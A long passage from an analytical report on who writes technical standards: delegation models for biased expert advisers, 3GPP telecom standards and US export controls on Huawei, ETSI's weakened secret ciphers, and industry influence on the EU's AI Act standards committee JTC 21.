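*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reached a similar but more general conclusion, that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless the conflict between their interests is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A developer that fears a veto will shape its proposal to avoid one, and a committee that lacks the facts may reject a good proposal.

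In the table's last column, the committee fixes a minimum strictness equal to *b* in advance and accepts anything the developer chooses above it. The economist Bengt Holmström pioneered the study of this kind of limited delegation. The loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for any bias up to 0.5. When the bias is 0.35, excluding the developer is better than letting it choose freely, but including it with a minimum is better still. A legislature could do this by putting the minimum in the statute and leaving the rest to a standard.

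In a final ballot, voters can only approve or reject a standard, not choose a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on decisions of this type, found that an uninformed decision-maker who listens to a biased adviser gets the same outcome as one who lets the adviser decide. If the national bodies in a ballot know little and rely on a company's recommendation, taking away the company's vote may change nothing.

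### A committee that knows something already

The committee in the model knows nothing, but a real committee can consult independent evaluators and academics. Let *v* be the average squared error that remains when the committee uses everything it knows. It should let the developer decide only if *b*² is less than *v*.

Suppose that evaluators can narrow the right strictness to a band 0.3 wide. If every point in the band is equally likely, *v* is 0.3²/12, or 0.0075, and the committee should delegate only if the developer's bias is below 0.087. A developer with a bias of 0.1 would impose a loss of 0.01, so this committee would do better alone, where it would lose 0.0075. An ignorant committee would lose 0.083 alone, so it would gain a great deal by delegating to the same developer. Unverifiable advice also becomes worthless at a smaller bias than before, because it helps only if the bias is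 less than a quarter of the width of the band, or 0.075 here.

So the more a committee knows, the less bias it should tolerate in developers' advice. Hiring evaluators reduces the committee's errors and also reduces what it loses by excluding developers. But *v* grows as the committee's knowledge goes out of date, so a committee that can safely exclude developers this year may need them next year if it stops paying for new tests.

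### When the committee can check

Advice is worth much more if the committee can verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with one that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose that five companies sell face-matching systems that wrongly match strangers one, two, three, four and five times in a thousand tries, and that each can prove its own figure. The committee assumes that a silent company has the average error rate of the silent companies. If they all stay silent, that average is three, so the two best companies gain by publishing their figures. The average of the remaining companies is then four, so the company with a rate of three publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5, and the company with a rate of four publishes. The committee can then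 work out the rate of the one company left, so it learns all five rates even though each company acted only in its own interest.

The committee must know which way each company wants to sway it. A company wants the product it sells to appear accurate, and if it opposes a limit as impractical, it wants the limit to appear hard to meet. If it offers no evidence that the limit is impractical, the committee should suspect that the limit is easy to meet.

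This reasoning can fail when the committee doesn't know whether a company has any evidence to show, a problem the economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose that test results are spread evenly from worst to best, and that one company in four has not run the test. The committee can't assume the worst about a silent company, because that company may have no result. Companies with results in the bottom third then do best by keeping quiet. In general, if a share *q* of companies have no result, the share of the others that can hide their results is √*q*/(1 + √*q*). Even if only one company in a hundred has no result, the worst 9 per cent of the rest can hide theirs. This is a serious problem for AI standards, since outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

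A developer can also avoid learning things it would not want to disclose. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) describes an adviser who has to pay for information and whose research nobody can observe. The adviser passes on everything it learns because it never gains from investigating anything it would want to hide. Similarly, a developer that suspects its safeguard fails in some languages may decide not to test those languages, and then truthfully tell the committee that it has no evidence of a problem.

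If a rule requires every company to run the same test and report the result, no company can credibly claim to have nothing to report. But choosing the test may require inside knowledge.

### Setting advisers against each other

A committee that can't verify a statement may be able to find someone with a reason to attack it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that partisans can gather evidence better than a neutral investigator. If an investigator is rewarded only when the evidence changes the committee's decision, an investigator who has found a good argument for a stricter limit has no reason to look for one against it, because the two would cancel out and leave the limit unchanged. If the committee instead appoints one advocate for each side and rewards whoever wins, both have a reason to keep looking.

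Wagner likewise proposes pitting the dominant parties against one another to cut through excess information. In AI, it is hard to find a well-informed advocate for strict limits. Rival developers have the knowledge, but most would welcome a lenient limit. Consumer groups would argue for a strict one but can't inspect the systems. An independent evaluator with access to the models could fill that role, especially if its pay or reputation depended on finding failures. Ideally, someone other than the developers would pay for the work.

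Rivalry can also help if advisers are biased about different things. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) showed that a decision-maker with several questions and more than one adviser can learn far more than the single-question model suggests, sometimes everything. Suppose a software company wants a lax error limit but doesn't care which cameras the test uses, while a camera maker wants the test to use its own cameras but doesn't care about the limit. If each understands both subjects, the committee can ask the software company about cameras and the camera maker about the limit. In practice, the camera maker may know too little about the software to give useful advice on the limit.

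### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes a perfectly informed developer. If the developer's own average squared error is *e*, the average squared error from letting it decide is *b*² + *e*. A frontier developer may have a small error when judging what its best AI system can do and a large one when judging how a false accusation affects a family claiming benefits. If *e* is 0.06, even a committee that knows nothing should delegate only when the developer's bias, *b*, is below about 0.15.

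The developer also chooses what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, compared an expert who makes the decision with one who only advises. The expert who decides learns only what serves its own interests, while the one who advises also learns about the decision-maker's interests, because it has to persuade them. This weakens the simple model's case for delegation. A company that must convince a committee may run tests it would not run if it were writing the rule itself.

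A second assumption, that everybody already agrees on the question and needs only to pick a point on one scale, fails when a developer changes the question. This is called agenda-setting, and it was the form of influence that experts named most often to Wei and colleagues. A developer might persuade a committee to test how often a chatbot gives rude answers instead of whether it can help someone break into a bank's computers. The developer could then give honest advice about the limit on rude answers, and checking its figures would not reveal the problem. The committee can defend itself by deciding what the standard must cover before it asks developers for advice.

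In the model, the right strictness is also a matter of fact, but in practice it depends partly on a value judgement, as the face-matching limit does. The case for letting the developer decide applies only to the factual part.

Finally, the committee is supposed to know the size and direction of the bias, but even specialists disagree about the direction. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will seek rules that keep out newcomers, and Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape AI rules this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, though large ones have exploited existing rules. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using AI policy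 to affect competition.

Uncertainty about the bias makes delegation riskier. If a developer's bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, the committee's expected loss from delegating is the average of the squared biases, 0.10, which is more than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the developer. This is true even though the average bias, 0.25, is below the 0.29 threshold for delegating. For a numerical limit, the committee can narrow this uncertainty by asking each company to prove how its own product scores before it recommends a limit. If a company's product makes nine errors in a thousand tries and the company then recommends a limit of ten, the committee has a good idea of where the company's interest lies.

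## Telecom standards: the firms write the text

Mobile telecoms companies draft, test and approve the rules for their own products in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which has written the standards for 3G, 4G and 5G networks. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes it as a consortium of standards bodies from Europe, Japan, the US, China, India and South Korea. A company joins through one of these bodies, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). According to *6G* (2024), the standards bodies set general policy and publish the results, while the individual members have the right to contribute to the specifications.

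### From a proposal to a specification

Suppose a company invents a way for phones to save battery by listening less often for incoming calls. It would usually begin by proposing a study item, an exploratory phase that commits nobody to writing a standard. Engineers from several companies simulate the idea and its alternatives under conditions agreed in advance, such as how many phones share a mast and how fast the phones move. The working group collects the results in a technical report, and may conclude that the saving is too small to be worth pursuing.

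If the results are good, the idea's supporters propose a work item, meant to produce exact specifications. According to WhatTheSpec's *How a 3GPP document is made*, an independent guide to the rules, a working group refines the description of the work and then sends it to a plenary meeting for approval. The guide's archive holds 5,532 descriptions of new study items and 11,595 of new work items.

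*Networking for the Metaverse* (2023) describes how the writing is divided. One working group states the requirements, which might include that a sleeping phone must still ring within two seconds. Other groups design the architecture, deciding, for instance, which part of the network tracks when each phone is listening. Still others define the protocols, down to the individual bits of each message. 3GPP has 16 working groups: six for the radio link, six for services and the overall system, and four for the core network and terminals.

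Companies can propose wording fairly freely while a specification is still a draft. Once the plenary has approved it, anyone who wants to alter it, even to correct a mistake, must submit a change request. Under the procedure in 3GPP (2020), the company supplies the exact replacement text, explains why the change is needed and describes what will go wrong without it. An engineer who only objects that a clause won't work gives the group no text to adopt.

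The group decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, 3GPP's working procedures allow a vote, in which each member has one vote and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. Votes are rare, and companies with competing proposals usually negotiate a merged text between sessions. In 3GPP, unlike in ISO and IEC, the companies themselves vote, so a member can draft, comment, supply evidence and vote on the same clause.

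### Why the specifications work

A company that proposes a feature can't easily exaggerate its benefits, because its rivals simulate the same feature and some of them would prefer a different one. The group doesn't need to trust the inventor's figure for the battery saving if four competitors have tried to reproduce it. Dewatripont and Tirole recommended this kind of contest between partisan advisers, and here it happens without anyone appointing the advisers.

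The market then tests the text again. A phone from one manufacturer has to work on a network built by another, so an ambiguous clause soon shows up when a phone fails to connect. A working group also writes conformance tests that devices must pass. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* adds that 3GPP's releases, the packages in which it publishes new features, give manufacturers and network operators confidence to invest before the equipment exists.

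Most AI standards lack this second check. A telecom company that writes a bad clause may find that its own phones don't work, but if an AI developer writes a bad test for bias, its hiring tool will work as well as before and may be easier to sell. The success of 3GPP is therefore good evidence that firms can write a standard when errors hurt them, as they might in a standard for connecting AI agents to one another, but weak evidence about standards meant to protect people who have no part in writing them.

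### Patents and numbers

Companies also attend because a standard can make a patent very valuable. If every 5G phone must use a patented invention, every phone maker needs a licence from the patent's owner. A royalty of ten cents on each of a billion phones would bring in $100 million a year. A specification can also give one firm's products a competitive advantage, according to Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*.

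Standards bodies often ask patent owners to promise to license their patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. That limits what owners can charge, but they still earn more if the group picks their method. When two methods for saving battery power perform equally well, each inventor will argue for its own, and rivals will resist. Rivals have less reason to resist a complicated specification that includes everyone's patented methods, although companies that mostly pay royalties do have a reason to object.

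It also helps to have many engineers, since a firm with three can't follow 16 working groups. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) reports that Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, the three large makers of network equipment, led in both submitted and approved contributions to 5G. These counts are a crude measure, since a company can split one idea into several documents and a minor correction counts as much as a major invention.

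Baron and Kanevskaia counted attendance and found that Huawei had recently sent more people than any other organisation to 3GPP, to the group that writes the Wi-Fi standards, and to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. No company had led all three before. Western participants were still a large majority in each, and Chinese participants chaired fewer working groups than their share of attendance would suggest. But Huawei, like other large companies, held a disproportionately large number of chairs.

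Previous experience of standards work was the best predictor of who became a chair, and Huawei had hired far more people with that experience than any other company. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), from a US technology think tank, cites a study of 3GPP that found contributions from Chinese newcomers were significantly less likely to be accepted than those from established firms. Knowing how to get a text through a committee is also tacit knowledge, and a company that stays out of standards work for several years will lose some of it.

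### American firms hold back

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to give them most goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Under those rules, telling someone about a technology can count as exporting it, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design to a working group that included someone from Huawei might have been breaking the law.

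BIS meant work on 5G to continue. Its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts that it published a temporary licence on 22 May allowing companies to deal with Huawei as far as necessary to develop 5G standards. But standards organisations drew different conclusions about their other work. The IETF (2019) told its participants that the export rules generally don't cover information submitted to a process meant to end in open publication, and nearly all of its work fit that description.

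The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose Wi-Fi group Baron and Kanevskaia studied, also publishes journals. It barred Huawei's employees from reviewing other people's papers before publication. Its reason, quoted in Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019), was that the rules kept them out of activities "not generally open to the public". Chinese scientists protested, and the US government told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing. IEEE's president announced the end of the ban on 2 June in *IEEE Lifts Restrictions on Editorial and Peer Review Activities* (Moura, 2019).

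For those few days, Huawei's engineers could not point out errors in other people's unpublished papers. The legal problem arose because the process was confidential, and the IETF largely avoided it by working in public. A standards body that publishes its drafts and discussions can admit people whom a closed one would have to turn away.

3GPP also issued a statement, dated 3 June, about dealing with listed companies. Baron and Kanevskaia report that it too was later withdrawn after members objected. *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) describes a 3GPP meeting in California where the difficulty was how delegates from Huawei and from American companies could interact at all.

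In August 2019 BIS removed the 5G provision from the temporary licence because it thought the existing rules were enough. The same month it published an opinion that, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 46 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), prohibited companies from releasing non-public technology to listed firms while setting standards. Many American companies stopped taking part in working groups where Huawei was active, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021). The US restrictions on Huawei therefore led American engineers to leave these groups while Huawei's engineers stayed.

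### Three attempts to bring them back

On 18 June 2020 BIS changed the rules so that companies could disclose certain technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard. The US Department of Commerce said this covered technology that would not have needed a licence before Huawei was listed. BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. The commenters all generally welcomed the change, but most said companies still didn't know what they were allowed to do.

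One problem was that the exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Eight comments pointed out that other listed organisations belonged to standards bodies or had worked with them. An American engineer might not know that an employee of a listed organisation was present. One comment explained that in bodies organised by country, experts must declare their country affiliation but not their employer. Companies therefore had a reason to stay away from bodies that treat experts as individuals, as ISO does.

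Another problem was that the exemption covered technology but not software. Participants in standard-setting share simulation programs to show how well a proposed method performs. An American company could describe its battery-saving method to Huawei's engineers, but it might have needed a licence to let them run its simulation if the program was unpublished and covered by the export rules. Without that licence, the group would have lost a means of checking the company's claim.

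BIS tried again on 9 September 2022, extending the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and adding software and some cryptographic technology, provided the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. It had concluded that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing some low-level technology did.

This did not fully work either. In July 2024, BIS (2024) explained that since the 2020 rule it had listed more than 400 organisations under provisions the exemption did not cover. Companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and some of those bodies had begun to see the US as a poor place to hold meetings. A third rule widened the exemption again, more than five years after Huawei's listing.

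Much of this evidence comes from companies and associations that wanted fewer restrictions, including the 17 comments that warned of reduced American participation and leadership. BIS's account is more persuasive because the agency admitted that its rules had backfired, but BIS doesn't say how many engineers stayed away or for how long.

### What researchers have measured

Chen (2023), in *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem*, found that the restrictions reduced American firms' influence on 3GPP standards relative to Huawei's. This surprised Chen, since the restrictions were meant to protect American technology from Huawei. Chen also argues that companies respond to this kind of political risk by cooperating more with companies from their own country. That would weaken the checks that make 3GPP's evidence reliable, because companies learn most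 from a test run by a competitor with different interests.

Other companies filled part of the gap. In *Who steps into the void?*, Chen studied the standards proposals of 67 non-American companies other than Huawei in 535 3GPP meetings. Companies gained influence if they had the technical ability to replace one of the separated sides, particularly if the other participants already knew them. Companies that could pass information between the two sides also gained influence, but less where Huawei and the Americans worked on similar technology.

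A committee that loses one company can get some of the missing knowledge from another with similar products. Telecoms has dozens of such companies, but frontier AI has only a few. Chen's results also concern influence, so they don't show whether a group that lost American proposals still wrote equally good specifications or adopted a worse method that nobody present knew how to improve.

A standards body can ask a participating company to promise reasonable licences for its patents. One comment to BIS warned that an excluded company has both the opportunity and the incentive to "weaponize" any of its patents that the standard turns out to need. The committee would lack the company's promise and might not find out about the patents until manufacturers had built their products.

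### ETSI takes requested standards out of companies' hands

The European Commission worried more about companies' votes than about their attendance at meetings. Companies can join ETSI directly, whereas the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in European standards organisations, "in particular in ETSI", than the bodies that represent all the interests concerned. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* attributes this complaint partly to fears about foreign influence.

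Regulation 2022/2480, an amendment adopted on 14 December 2022, lets only national bodies adopt the standards the Commission requests. Only these bodies can decide whether to accept or refuse a request, start the new work needed to fulfil it, and revise or withdraw the resulting standard. Company engineers can still propose and draft the text. These restrictions do not apply to ETSI's many other standards, including the 5G specifications it publishes as a partner in 3GPP, unless the Commission has requested them.

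As with the vote on the face-matching clause, the committee loses very little knowledge. The most plausible loss comes at the start, when the national bodies decide whether to accept a request. That depends partly on whether anyone can write a workable standard by the deadline, and the companies may be the best judges of that. They can still warn the national bodies that a request is unrealistic, but they can't refuse it.

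The companies may not lose much influence either, because national representatives can still rely on advice from the people who wrote the draft. A European policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in standard-setting through substance and knowledge, not political pressure. A Commission forum on standardisation also attributed influence to the quality and number of delegates. If the policymaker and the forum are right, national bodies will rarely know when to use the veto that the reform gives them. The Commission avoided this problem for the AI Act by not asking ETSI for the standards.

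### Secret ciphers

ETSI had also made the opposite mistake of letting too few outsiders see the work. In 1998 its experts designed GEA-1, a cipher that scrambled the data people sent over early mobile internet connections. They kept the design secret, and manufacturers received it in confidence. The cipher used a 64-bit key, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have had to test up to 2⁶⁴ of them.

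Outside cryptographers eventually obtained the design. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that an attacker could break GEA-1 in about 2⁴⁰ steps, some 17 million times fewer than its 64-bit key should have required. GEA-1 loads its key into three registers, or short stores of bits. Two of the registers should together have had 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the loading procedure could produce only 2⁴⁰. An attacker could try all of those and look up the third register's state in a table prepared in advance. The researchers judged that this weakness was very unlikely to be accidental. ETSI responded that the designers had followed the export controls of the time, which limited the strength of encryption.

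ETSI also kept secret the ciphers for TETRA, its radio standard for police forces and emergency services, until the Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and published its findings in 2023. One cipher, TEA1, shortens its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. ETSI denied that this was a backdoor and again pointed to export controls. It later agreed to publish the algorithms.

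The designers of these ciphers probably had enough expertise and most likely knew how weak the ciphers were, but the police officers who relied on the radios did not know. Governments wanted encryption that their agencies could break, so the conflict of interest was not mainly commercial. By keeping the design secret, ETSI excluded the people who had the skill to find the weakness and a professional reason to announce it.

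The clause for testing dangerous capabilities can still use unpublished hacking exercises if it follows a principle from cryptography. A cipher should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. An AI standard can likewise keep the individual test questions secret and publish the methods for choosing them, running the test and scoring the answers. Outsiders could then find out if the test is too easy, and the developer still wouldn't learn the questions.

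The restrictions on Huawei deprived committees of American companies' proposals and of some of the software needed to check them. ETSI's voting rule removed hardly any knowledge. Keeping the ciphers secret prevented independent criticism, and that loss took by far the longest to discover. American companies and their associations complained to the government within 15 months of Huawei's listing, but 23 years passed before anyone published an attack on GEA-1.

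## The EU's AI standards committee: developers sit beside other experts

JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. In its working groups, employees of AI developers draft text alongside academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Unlike the companies in 3GPP, the developers don't vote on the finished standards, because only national standards bodies can adopt them. Ideally the developers would supply the facts, and the other experts would notice when a proposal suited a company better than the public.

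### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that follows the final Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.

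Harmonised standards used to deal with health and safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Under the AI Act, they must also help to protect fundamental rights. For instance, the Act requires any risk left after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", and no measurement can determine what that means. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore needs people who understand discrimination and the law as much as it needs people who build AI systems.

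The committee has five working groups. The one on operational aspects drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company shows that its system meets the law. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes this group. Another group works on cybersecurity, and a third, which covers foundational and societal aspects, is drafting a standard on the records AI systems should keep.

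EU law gives consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups one organisation each to represent them in standards work, but these organisations cannot vote. The Commission pays the consumer organisation, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000, for all their standards work, not only AI. This is not much money for the work involved. ETUC's representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job, and someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

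In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text and can't vote. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission assesses it against the Act and the request before publishing the reference that creates the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

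### Two counts of the members

Counts differ on whether industry has a majority on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described, by themselves or others, as members of the committee. The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, instead sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented.

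| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Online profiles and posts, 143 people | Experts' own answers |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 and 24 people) | Less than half |
| Other experts | 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society | More than half: civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

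Both counts could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 24 consultants as industry because consultants don't have to say who pays them, and some of their clients may be technology companies. A consultant who filled in the questionnaire might reasonably have chosen "independent". Moving those 24 people out of the industry group would reduce industry's share in the first count from 55 per cent to 38 per cent.

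Corporate Europe Observatory also missed many members. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, industry's share could have been anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the missing 57 came from companies or consultancies, to 68 per cent, if all of them did. A consultant who hopes to sell advice about the AI Act has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention it online. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, since people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate.

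The Commission's account changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still had the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire, but said it had no official statistics. These would have been hard to produce, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

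The national bodies' own AI committees may matter more, since they decide how each country votes. More than half of the French committee's members came from industry and 4 per cent came from civil society. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch committee listed 52 members, 30 of them from industry. It included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

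Membership is also a poor guide to who does the drafting. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If all five worked for developers, it would hardly matter that most of the other members did not.

### One employer, several countries

A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each one and send experts to JTC 21 through all of them. An expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries raising their hands and giving very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company.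 Several people also suspected that large companies paid consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office.

This can mislead a committee even if every expert is honest. Suppose seven experts judge a clause independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If all seven repeat the view of one employer, they will be right only as often as the employer is, which may be less than 70 per cent if the company has a stake in the answer. At JTC 21 meetings, speakers give their name and country, so the other members may not know whether they are hearing independent judgements or one employer's view repeated.

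Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee has agreed. But one member said much depends on delivery, since a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or ask for clarification at just the right moment. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission pointed out that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin.

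A company may gain more influence by writing first than by any of this. A working group often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that companies offer their internal policies, and that whoever already has a policy can set the frame. Such a policy may contain the experience of running a system that a committee lacks. It also describes what the company already does, so the company will have to change very little to meet a standard based on it.

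Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted stricter standards, and several of them spoke anonymously. Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify a clause that changed because of the seven raised hands. But the accounts of companies working through several delegations are consistent, and many of the same large technology companies appear on the published lists of both the French and British committees.

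### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 sometimes had an existing standard to draw on. ISO and IEC had published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee responsible for that standard, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers (developers that put their systems on the market) to have a quality management system. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also became JTC 21's editor for this subject.

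Other experts found that the standard didn't fit the Act. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. Risk in the standard also meant risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

That difference could decide whether a company repairs a faulty product. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly marks down older applicants and would cost €2 million to repair. A company considering risk to itself could compare that cost with the fines and lost customers it expects, and might leave the tool as it is. If it has to manage risk to applicants, it must start with how many people the tool harms and how badly.

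The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and change whatever did not match the Act. By then the dispute had delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected, without offering proof, that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work in ISO and IEC, where they faced less opposition.

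If developers had stayed out, JTC 21 probably would have saved that year, but it would still have needed someone who knew how a company builds and monitors an AI system. The mixed membership worked as intended. According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level until JTC 21 considered it as part of a law. The international committee had plenty of technical expertise but too few people thinking about the rights of a rejected job applicant.

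### What the Commission's reviewers can catch

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards related to one another. The Commission says the review showed that it has the expertise to assess the finished standards itself. It had previously paid the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, but several of the firm's employees sit on JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI drafts. In its position on the EU's standardisation reform, ANEC says it wants the Commission to go further and set up a permanent team of assessors from several disciplines.

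The reviewers use a checklist to assess whether a standard is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and can show objectively that a product complies. The imagined clause on face matching is clear, and any laboratory could repeat the test, although a useless program can pass it. A reviewer trained in statistics might notice that loophole, but no reviewer could tell from the text whether the 1 per cent limit is far too lenient for the products now on sale.

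The review therefore protects the public much better against a text that contradicts the Act, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, than against a numerical limit that merely suits the industry. The Commission also considers itself unable to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. So if a limit is too lax, JTC 21's other experts have the best chance of correcting it, and they need the developers' figures to do so.

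### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private bodies meet behind closed doors to write rules with legal force. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified public access to them.

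The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry that September, she wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that she found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal refers to it. On that view, the public's right to read the finished standard does not extend to the minutes of the meetings that produced it.

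Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. It listed what this would involve:

- The Commission would publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants would declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public would have access to minutes and working documents.
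- The Commission would do more to balance the interests represented.

The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, which would deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise".

The Commission is right that JTC 21 would lose knowledge under this rule, and the committee would recover only part of it through comments. The Ombudsman had also asked specifically about conflict-of-interest rules, so the Commission had good reason to discuss them.

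Corporate Europe Observatory's list doesn't include a ban on people with conflicts. A committee can require an engineer to disclose that they work for Microsoft and still let them keep drafting. Publishing affiliations would also make the experts' advice more useful, because the other members could see whether seven experts who agree are independent or share an employer.

The other demands could deprive the committee of some expertise. A consultant might leave rather than name a client. If the minutes were public, an engineer might hesitate to describe a safeguard that had failed. The loss from public minutes is probably small, since competitors already attend the meetings and a company that wants to keep a failure secret has reason not to mention it there. The IETF develops internet standards in public, and large companies still send many people to it. A better balance of members would reduce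 expertise if the committee achieved it by limiting each company to one engineer, but not if the EU paid for more people from universities and consumer groups.

The Commission raised other objections. In January 2025 it said that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes and the list of participants widely. A year later it added that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies depend on selling standards, so publishing complete drafts might hurt them. But publishing the number of experts each company sends probably wouldn't reduce sales, and it wouldn't reveal anyone's name.

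The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026, saying that the transparency problem remained open (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and summarised her decision in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

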